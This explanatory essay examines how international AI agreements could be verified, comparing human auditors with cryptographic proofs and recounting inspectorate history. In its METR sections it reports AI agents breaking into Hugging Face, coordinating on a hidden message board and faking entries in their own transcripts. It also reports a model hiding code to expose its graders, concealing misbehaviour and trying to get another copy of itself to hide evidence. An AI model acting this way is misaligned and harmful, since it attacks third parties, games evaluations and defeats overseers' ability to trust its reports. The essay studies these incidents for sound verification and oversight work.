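# Trusted auditors and cryptographic proofs in AI verification

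## What AI verification must show, and what has to stay secret

AI verification means checking the claims a state or company makes about its own AI work, such as how large a model it trained, which tests the model passed, or what its chips were doing last month. Governments take an interest in it because a state that holds back a powerful model until the model passes safety tests can fall behind a rival that makes the same promise and cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification could be crucial to both reaching and keeping such agreements.

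The prover makes a claim, and the verifier wants to know whether it is true. Under some agreements, each state has to be both at once. A trusted intermediary, either a person or an institution, may see the prover's secrets and tell the verifier only the agreed result. A financial auditor does this for shareholders, who read a short opinion instead of the company's books. Alternatively, the prover can provide evidence that the verifier can check for itself, such as a mathematical proof or a chip's signature showing that a stated computation took place. Many designs combine the two approaches.

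### The conflict between openness and security

A prover could settle most doubts by letting the verifier look at everything, but this would expose its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Training code and data contain methods that competitors want. Records of use could show what an intelligence service asks its models, or which weapons programme relies on them. The locations of AI chips can also be sensitive. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that armed forces which see these chips as part of their military power will not want a rival to know where all of them are.

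Arms control faced this conflict long before AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other monitors it. To deter cheating, monitoring must detect it with at least some minimum probability, τ_min. But monitoring also reveals other secrets, such as a base's weak points, and beyond some level of openness, τ_max, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal. If spying alone cannot detect cheating often enough, a deal is possible only when τ_min ≤ τ_max. The severity of this trade-off depends largely on which other secrets are kept at the sites to be inspected. A ban on producing fissile material sends inspectors to a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning it into weapons could send them to many military bases. Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq's dealings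 with inspectors after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow the regime. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, though that figure includes all the arming in them, not just the part that the trade-off caused.

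A data centre looks like a hard case by this standard, since the evidence of compliance sits on the same machines as the weights, the users' data and perhaps the military work. Harack and colleagues suggest that the severity of the trade-off depends partly on how much a check reveals beyond the point at issue, so a check that showed only compliance might face no trade-off at all. This matters because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal is always available if monitoring does not harm security, however tempting it is to cheat. This theoretical result assumes that the parties can make monitoring as good as they need it to be. Vaynman argues in the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leadership or social unrest, can also open the way to arms control between adversaries.

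### State A's claim about data centre D

Suppose that, under an agreement with State B, State A declares at the end of a quarter that its data centre D ran only declared work, that no training run there exceeded 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication), and that the model it has deployed is the one that passed an agreed test. State B wants to verify this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats checking that no large training run took place and checking that a model's test results are authentic as separate goals with separate approaches, and State A's claim involves both. Verifying the claim has five requirements: State A must have done the computation correctly, on the model in question, with nothing undeclared running beside it, and using a test that captures what the parties wanted to control, and State B must be able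 to establish all this without learning State A's secrets.

Correctness is the narrowest of these. If State A reports that the model gave a dangerous answer to 3 of 1,000 test questions, correctness requires that someone ran those questions through a model, using the agreed program, and counted three dangerous answers. The same requirement applies to the operation counts in the training records.

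Even a perfectly executed test applies only to the model tested, so State B must separately verify that the currently deployed weights are the ones that were tested. State A could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a different one. It could also submit the right model in March and retrain it in April.

Showing that D did nothing else is harder, since it is a negative claim. Harack and colleagues note how lopsided the burden is: a state can show that a declared facility exists by opening it, but has no comparable way to show that an undeclared one does not. What helps is that computing power is finite, so the more of it the prover accounts for, the less remains for anything hidden. Say that D has 50,000 chips and that each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A quarter lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so the most that D can do is

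50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

If State A can show where 40 percent of that capacity went, fewer than 10^26 operations are left unaccounted for, so no hidden run above the limit can have taken place wholly inside D during the quarter. The remaining capacity could still cover smaller undeclared jobs, or D's share of a larger run that began in an earlier quarter or was split among several data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that such splitting will become practical with little loss of efficiency. The calculation also depends on an accurate count of chips. Baker and colleagues similarly separate accounting for the use of known data centres from making sure that no hidden ones exist. State A's claim does not address the second problem, so State B could verify all of it and still miss a data centre E.

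Checking at D cannot show whether the test captures what the parties wanted to control. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier may prove that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a risk test, and still not know whether X and Y address the danger that led to the agreement. Under the limit of 10^26 operations, for example, State A might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, and start a "new" run of the same size from the finished weights. Each run obeys the limit, but the resulting model has had 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training.

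Finally, the secrecy requirement limits how State A can meet the others. Handing over the weights would help with correctness and identity but would completely violate secrecy.

### Terms for the checks

A predicate is a yes-or-no condition written precisely enough for a machine to check. "Every training run used at most 10^26 operations" becomes a predicate once the parties agree on what counts as an operation and when two runs count as one. "The model is safe" is not precise enough, so the parties would have to replace it with a narrower condition.

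A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of data that lets others detect later changes without revealing the data itself. It is usually made with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string (256 bits in the common standard SHA-256). Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. On the day of the test, State A would hash its weights together with a secret random number and give State B the result. The random number stops State B from confirming guesses about the weights.

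A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. State A could use one to show that its committed weights produce the reported test score while keeping the weights secret, but the computation needed to make such a proof is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

Soundness means that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. It covers only the statement being proved, so a sound proof that a log contains no run above 10^26 operations is worth little if State A left a run out of the log.

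An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about which software the chip is running. State B checks the signature against a key it has reason to believe belongs to a genuine chip, usually because the manufacturer vouches for the key. Anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can forge attestations that pass this check.

Re-execution means running recorded work again to see whether it gives the recorded result. It needs little new mathematics, but whoever repeats the work must have the model and the data. The parties therefore have to agree on a person or machine that is allowed to hold them.

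### The neutral inspector and the cryptographers' alternative

States have long dealt with secrets by admitting a neutral party. The standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how IAEA analysts compare what a state declares with what inspectors collect in the field and what the agency finds elsewhere, including news reports, scientific papers and information from other states. To escape detection, a false declaration has to agree with both of the other sources. The declarations stay confidential. Krawec proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers or data centre operators would file a private inventory of their hardware, down to the memory and cooling systems, with a central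 authority. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no authority exists that could demand it.

Rivals would have to agree on an auditor they all trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists human-led audits among the available methods but notes that they require some access and trust. Where the parties cannot agree on an auditor, the brief describes checks built into hardware as particularly attractive. It reports that some experts expect hardware suitable for use between rival states to be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think this is impossible.

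Cryptographers set out to remove the neutral party. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) asked how much a proof must reveal beyond the truth of the theorem. An ordinary proof reveals much more, because its reader also learns why the theorem holds. They replaced the written proof with a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions, and accepted a tiny chance of error.

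Their example uses the remainders left on division by a large number m. Some are "square remainders", meaning that a square number leaves them, and nobody knows a fast way to tell which ones without the prime factors of m. A prover who has the factors wants to show that a number x is not a square remainder while keeping the factors secret. The verifier picks a random number r, secretly flips a coin, and sends the remainder of either r² or x·r², depending on the result. If the claim is true, r² always gives a square remainder and x·r² never does, so the prover can use the factors to tell how the coin fell. If the claim is false, both give random square remainders and the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim passes n rounds with probability 2^−n, or about one in a trillion for 40 rounds.

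A verifier that follows the rules learns nothing from the answers, because it already knows them from its own coin flips. A verifier that cheats might send 42 instead of a properly made message and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square remainder, which it may have been unable to work out itself. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of the work, use this flaw to explain why their definition of zero knowledge has to cover dishonest verifiers, and they give a more elaborate protocol that meets it. Their stated aim is that a zero-knowledge proof should be able to replace a trusted party wherever a protocol would be secure if that party vouched for the prover. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover's machine or know its program, but it does need to trust that its own coin flips are random.

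The method works for much more than square remainders. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption exists, there is a zero-knowledge proof for every statement in the class NP, which is roughly every statement a computer could check quickly given the right evidence. One such statement is "The weights behind this commitment produce this score on this test", with the weights as the evidence. The method can't prove "Data centre D ran nothing else" without further help, because that statement is about a building, and a mathematical proof can cover only the data that someone has recorded there.

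Szabo's *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001) turned the cryptographers' aim into a design rule. His main evidence was the certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. The designers of secure web connections had assumed that somebody trustworthy would do this, and Verisign, the market leader, went on to charge several hundred dollars for a certificate when the encryption software cost users a few dollars. Certificates are now free for many websites, so his complaint about price is dated, but browsers still depend on the authorities to be honest and competent. Szabo recommends replacing the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", as other security researchers had. "State B trusts the inspectorate" then becomes "State B is vulnerable to the inspectorate", which is easier to analyse.

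Szabo writes that no protocol is fully free of trust assumptions, and that the realistic gain is usually to replace a complicated and expensive third party with a simpler one plus some mathematics. Attestation is one of his examples. A user who can check what code a server is running needs to trust the server's operator much less, but must still trust the company that made the chip. Szabo also concedes that established intermediaries such as Visa are valuable and will be around for a long time. He objects when designers invent a new intermediary because they could not solve the problem themselves, and an AI inspectorate would be a new intermediary.

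### Four questions for every mechanism

Szabo's substitution applies to machines and formulas as well as to people. A trust assumption is anything that must hold for a check's result to be reliable, such as an inspector's honesty or the integrity of a chip. Comparing an inspector with a proof requires listing the assumptions behind each, most of which can be found by asking four questions.

Each method relies on different people being honest. An audit relies on the auditor, and perhaps on whoever pays or appoints the auditor. An attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof establishes its statement even if the prover is dishonest, but someone still has to vouch that the records behind the statement describe what happened at D.

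Some parts of a verification system must remain unbroken, such as a hash function, an encryption scheme, or the seal on a server cabinet. These can fail even when everyone behaves well.

Any assessment of *what leaks* has to allow for a verifier that misbehaves, as in the example of the number 42. It also has to include what the prover reveals just by taking part. If State A declares two training runs in the quarter, State B learns something about the pace of State A's programme before any check begins.

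State B would notice some failures but not others. If State A changes its weights after committing to them, the fingerprints no longer match, and State B knows at once that something is wrong, though not what. But someone who has stolen a chip's signing key can produce attestations that pass every check a genuine one would pass, so State B would keep receiving favorable reports from D.

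## What a human auditor does that a fixed test cannot

Some AI developers already let outside auditors act as trusted intermediaries, though only voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this a regular profession, much like financial auditing. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models and the risks that follow, published detailed accounts of two such exercises in 2026. Its June report covers OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its August report covers a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

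### From scope to publication

An audit begins with an agreement about what to examine. For the July incident, OpenAI and METR settled on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists topics it did not cover, such as how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to OpenAI, agents continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July, but that was also out of scope.

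An audit with a narrow scope can produce a report that is true but misleading, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might examine a well-guarded public model while a riskier one runs inside the company, or the developer might relax a filter a week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company can also protect its public service but leave its model weights exposed. State B therefore has to trust the auditor to publish what the scope excluded and to refuse a scope that avoids the main danger, while State A has to trust the auditor to keep to the agreed questions.

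The parties then agree on what the auditor can access. The minimum is black-box access, in which the auditor queries the model and reads its replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need access to the model's internal workings, which allows stronger attacks, and to documents about how the developer built it. Auditors have since gained some of this access. For the June report, METR (2026) could query the final model and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and use OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

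The August investigators saw more of the company's records but had less access to the model. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Nor could they search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI extracted the data for them.

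This arrangement requires State B to trust that the prover has handed over everything relevant, but an auditor can partly test that. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only 3, so most of the activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI then supplied a larger set. When METR repeated the test, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a transcript in the set. The test still relied on OpenAI's copy of the message board.

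Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much access auditors have and how much they take on trust. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some documents, key staff | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
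| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of chip use, interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All weights and training data, any process or decision | Collusion, compromised monitoring equipment or chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

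When these levels were published in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. AAL-2 was expected by the middle of the year and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon. State A's claim about data centre D would need AAL-4, the "treaty-grade" level, because State B has to assume that State A may be cheating. Auditors at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value, and even at AAL-2 they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-4 also requires more than human inspection, since it relies on attestation and tamper-evident logs.

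Auditors test the model with their own private questions, try to defeat its safeguards and, at AAL-2, repeat some of the developer's internal tests to see whether the results hold. They also interview staff to learn whether decisions follow the written policy. State B depends on the auditors' skill and on State A not seeing the tests in advance, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. State A may also have to give outsiders a version of its model with the safeguards removed.

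Auditors can then change their plan when they find something unexpected. METR's first search of the transcripts for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. Investigators found examples while following up on a later search, so they designed a new search specifically for tampering. It identified at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked a command or its output. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A test fixed before the first visit would have missed all the fakes that METR found. A cryptographic commitment would not have helped either, because hashing the transcripts would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

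To follow up, an auditor needs the cooperation of the party being audited. The investigators had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. State B has to trust the auditor to keep asking, and State A has to trust that the new requests concern the agreed questions and are not a search for other secrets.

The prover reviews the draft for secrets before publication, which also gives it a chance to remove embarrassing findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the June report. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

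The terms for the August report were somewhat better. OpenAI could still redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than a hundred. But METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, and it stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted, a claim State B has to take on trust from the auditor.

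METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows a different weakness. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the release of its own information. If State A had this option, State B would see only the audits that State A allowed to finish. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring the auditor to announce each audit when it starts.

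Published findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so they want each report to state the conditions that would invalidate it.

### When a test stops measuring what it should

A predicate has advantages over a human auditor's review. The parties agree on it in advance, and everyone who applies it to the same data gets the same answer. It also limits what the verifier may ask, which matters to a state that fears spying. State B can decide whether a recorded training run exceeded 10^26 operations without relying on anyone's opinion. The difficulty comes when the written condition no longer matches the parties' actual concern, because someone has to notice the mismatch.

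Suppose that State A may deploy a model only if its "50% time horizon" is below 24 hours. This measure is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR estimates it. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and measures how consistently the model finishes each one. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on this test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

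| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Below 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | No |

None of these ways to score a cheating attempt is obviously right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

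METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. A program applying that rule would have returned 11.3 hours and cleared the model for deployment. METR instead reported all three numbers and said that none was a robust measurement. From benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This finding is weaker than a measurement but more informative than a passing score of 11.3 hours. It rests partly on figures from OpenAI, the prover, so a verifier that distrusts OpenAI should discount it.

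The parties could try to write the exception in advance, for example by voiding any result where the model cheats in more than 5 percent of its attempts. That rule might well have caught this case, but someone would still have to decide which attempts count as cheating, and models can find tricks that the parties did not foresee. METR also suspects that the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so an auditor has to consider whether the test is at fault. If the result is voided, the states still need a judgement about the model.

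### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Computer logs can show that agents broke into Hugging Face, but the right response depends partly on why they did it. If they did it to get the answers to a test, hiding the answers better might prevent a repeat. If they did it to deceive the program that graded them, the results of other automated tests become harder to trust.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. Roughly 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack "seemed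 primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

The agents' earlier actions support this reading. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the answer to any of their tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They had no method for making a stolen flag look legitimate, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such transcript check. An investigator who looked only at the test's actual configuration could not have worked out this motive, because it depended on the agents' mistaken belief that their transcripts would be checked.

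METR also had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. The agents labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both motives. When the labelling agent picked one main motive for each attacker, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. A predicate that searched for any mention of a motive would have found the two almost equally common.

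These percentages are rough. METR did not have time to inspect the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled the transcripts, was also the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers, and METR found that the labeller often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The fact that the agents could already generate the flags is better evidence of their motive than the labels.

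### Deciding whether a safety argument is sound

A developer may also present a safety case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* describes this as a structured, well-evidenced argument that a particular use of AI is safe. Airlines and the oil and gas industry already use safety cases. A program can confirm that the developer ran every test listed in the argument and that the model passed, but deciding whether those results support the conclusion takes judgement. The same result can mean different things in different circumstances.

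In the June report, METR describes seeing GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour. OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour, which suggested that it would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because training could have taught the model to evade the monitoring. A fixed test that allowed at most ten incidents a month would pass that model whether it had become safer or only better at hiding misbehaviour.

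If an auditor finds both many incidents and few incidents worrying, State A could fairly object that it has no way to clear itself. The auditor can address this by testing the monitoring directly. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities. If State A's monitoring withstood similar attacks, a low incident count would be much better evidence of safety. But such testing needs deep access to internal systems, which METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot provide.

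### Errors, secrets and cost

Auditors make mistakes that a fixed program would not. Until their third visit, the August investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of the agents' project, but it was usually an agent's name. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and it produced over a thousand pages of analysis. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. The team also no longer remembers some of the searches it mentions in its description of its methods, so nobody could repeat the investigation exactly.

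Two competent auditors can also reach different results from the same evidence. METR could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack, but OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and found 6. METR counted at least 20 percent of agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts under its strict definition, and about 50 percent under some of its earlier, looser criteria. Using several independent teams at AAL-4, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would expose such differences, but State A and State B would still have to decide which team to believe.

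An auditor also creates a secrecy problem because it cannot forget what it has seen. After a proof, State B knows one more fact about State A's model, but an inspector who has read State A's training records may remember for years the methods that would help a competitor. Companies can limit the damage by using confidentiality agreements, admitting only part of the audit team and keeping the material on their premises. These precautions can make a report less accurate. METR could not recheck the transcripts while writing parts of its August report away from OpenAI's offices, so it could not say for certain whether one agent had carried out an experiment that the report describes.

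Software might let auditors see less. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a design in which the developer does not share its model with the auditor and the auditor does not share its tests with the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system using enclaves, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Such a system would protect confidentiality better in a planned test than in an open-ended investigation, where the auditor does not yet know what to look for.

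The published figures suggest that even short audits are expensive. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, or at most 18 person-days, not counting the weeks of drafting and revision. The team also used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which is more than $22,000 per person-day on site. That total falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI provided the access free, and METR took no payment for the work. METR estimated that a full investigation, including the causes of the behaviour in training, could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

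## Espionage and political pressure on international inspectors

OpenAI chose METR as its auditor and could have stopped inviting it back. An international inspectorate serves states that are often rivals, most of which have intelligence services. Its inspectors may spy on the host, and outsiders may spy on the inspectorate and obtain the host's secrets. Member states may also distort its findings or remove a leader they dislike. These problems need different remedies, because vetting inspectors does not stop outside hackers and network security does not stop member states from voting out a director.

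### American eavesdropping through UNSCOM

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. National governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Reports in early 1999 described two American eavesdropping operations that used UNSCOM's presence in Iraq, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

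The Clinton administration confirmed in January 1999 that it had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the administration said UNSCOM had asked for help finding out how Iraq hid its weapons. American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the intelligence that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. The same security services guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intelligence the Americans kept was useful to the United States, which wanted to overthrow him. Unnamed sources in the UN Secretary-General's office told reporters that this intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

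The other operation remains an allegation, though a detailed one. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites by video. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them. The antennas picked up communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops, most of them unrelated to banned weapons. Neither Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, nor his successor Richard Butler was told, although the CIA reportedly informed their American deputy, Charles Duelfer.

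Gellman relied on documents and anonymous government employees. Springer noted in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have found anything that didn't belong. But some of UNSCOM's technical staff had noticed unexplained radio bursts from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over.

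American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting an international inspection system but had judged discovery unlikely. The operation would benefit their intelligence service, but its discovery would mostly harm UNSCOM. State B could likewise be harmed by spying it had no part in, since a third country's spy on the inspection team could give State A a reason to close data centre D to everyone.

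Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and all monitoring in October when the spying reports appeared, but the reports made it harder to send UNSCOM back. Iraq had long said that the inspectors were a cover for espionage, and now the American government had confirmed part of the charge. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

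### A hacking team and a dismissal at the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stocks around the world. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their hired car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network and capturing users' login details. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* identifies the men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. One of them had a receipt for a taxi to the airport from a street behind a GRU barracks. They also had train tickets to Switzerland, and one of their laptops showed searches for a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW.

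Dutch officials said they had acted before the team got into the OPCW's systems. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as "big fantasies", according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The equipment and the receipt are strong evidence of who the men were and what they were doing, but why they were doing it is less certain. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the operation was connected. A state that gives secrets to an inspectorate therefore also has to trust the inspectorate's network and those of any laboratories the inspectorate uses.

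In 2002 the OPCW came under political pressure from its own members. On 21 March the United States asked its Executive Council to call for the resignation of the director-general, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat whose term the member states had renewed by acclamation less than two years earlier. The motion won 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States then secured a special conference of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April. Of the 98 states taking part, 48 voted to remove him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained.

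Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003, the tribunal found that the conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, for "extremely vague" reasons, and without giving him a proper hearing. Bustani had not asked for his job back. The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded him the rest of his pay and €50,000 in moral damages.

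The unlawful dismissal and the American role in it are therefore well established, but the motive is not. The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management and of damaging staff morale. He has said it wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have weakened the case for war. He also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions, but the judges decided in his favour without ruling on that claim. The case does not show that anyone altered an inspection report. However, it showed future directors-general that they could lose their job for displeasing a major contributor, and that a legal remedy might arrive only after a successor had taken over.

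### Iran and the IAEA

Iran accuses the IAEA of bias and fears that inspectors' information will reach an enemy. On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty that gives inspectors access to its nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of helping bring about both the board's resolution and the bombing. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) gives Iran's reasons as security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes.

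The Board based its finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The order of events made the agency look partisan, but it is not evidence that the finding was false. On the day of the first attack, Grossi told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, though he did not issue the condemnation Iran wanted.

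Grossi and Araghchi agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites by 19 November 2026. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

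At the November meeting, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, questioned whether inspection data could help someone plan further strikes. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, an account sympathetic to Iran, reports that he cited American threats and reports of rewards for information about Iranian scientists and sites. These suggest that the United States wants such information, but not that the IAEA has supplied it. Iran has reason to worry even if the inspectors are honest, because they report to a Board on which the United States sits, and an accurate description of a site could help an attacker as much as a leak would.

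### Safeguards and their costs

UNMOVIC's rules were meant to correct UNSCOM's faults. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, proposed in its *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) that most inspectors be UN employees, forbidden to take instructions from any government, and that they come from as many countries as possible. They would agree to strict confidentiality rules and share sensitive details, such as the date of an inspection, only with colleagues who needed them. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would receive none in return.

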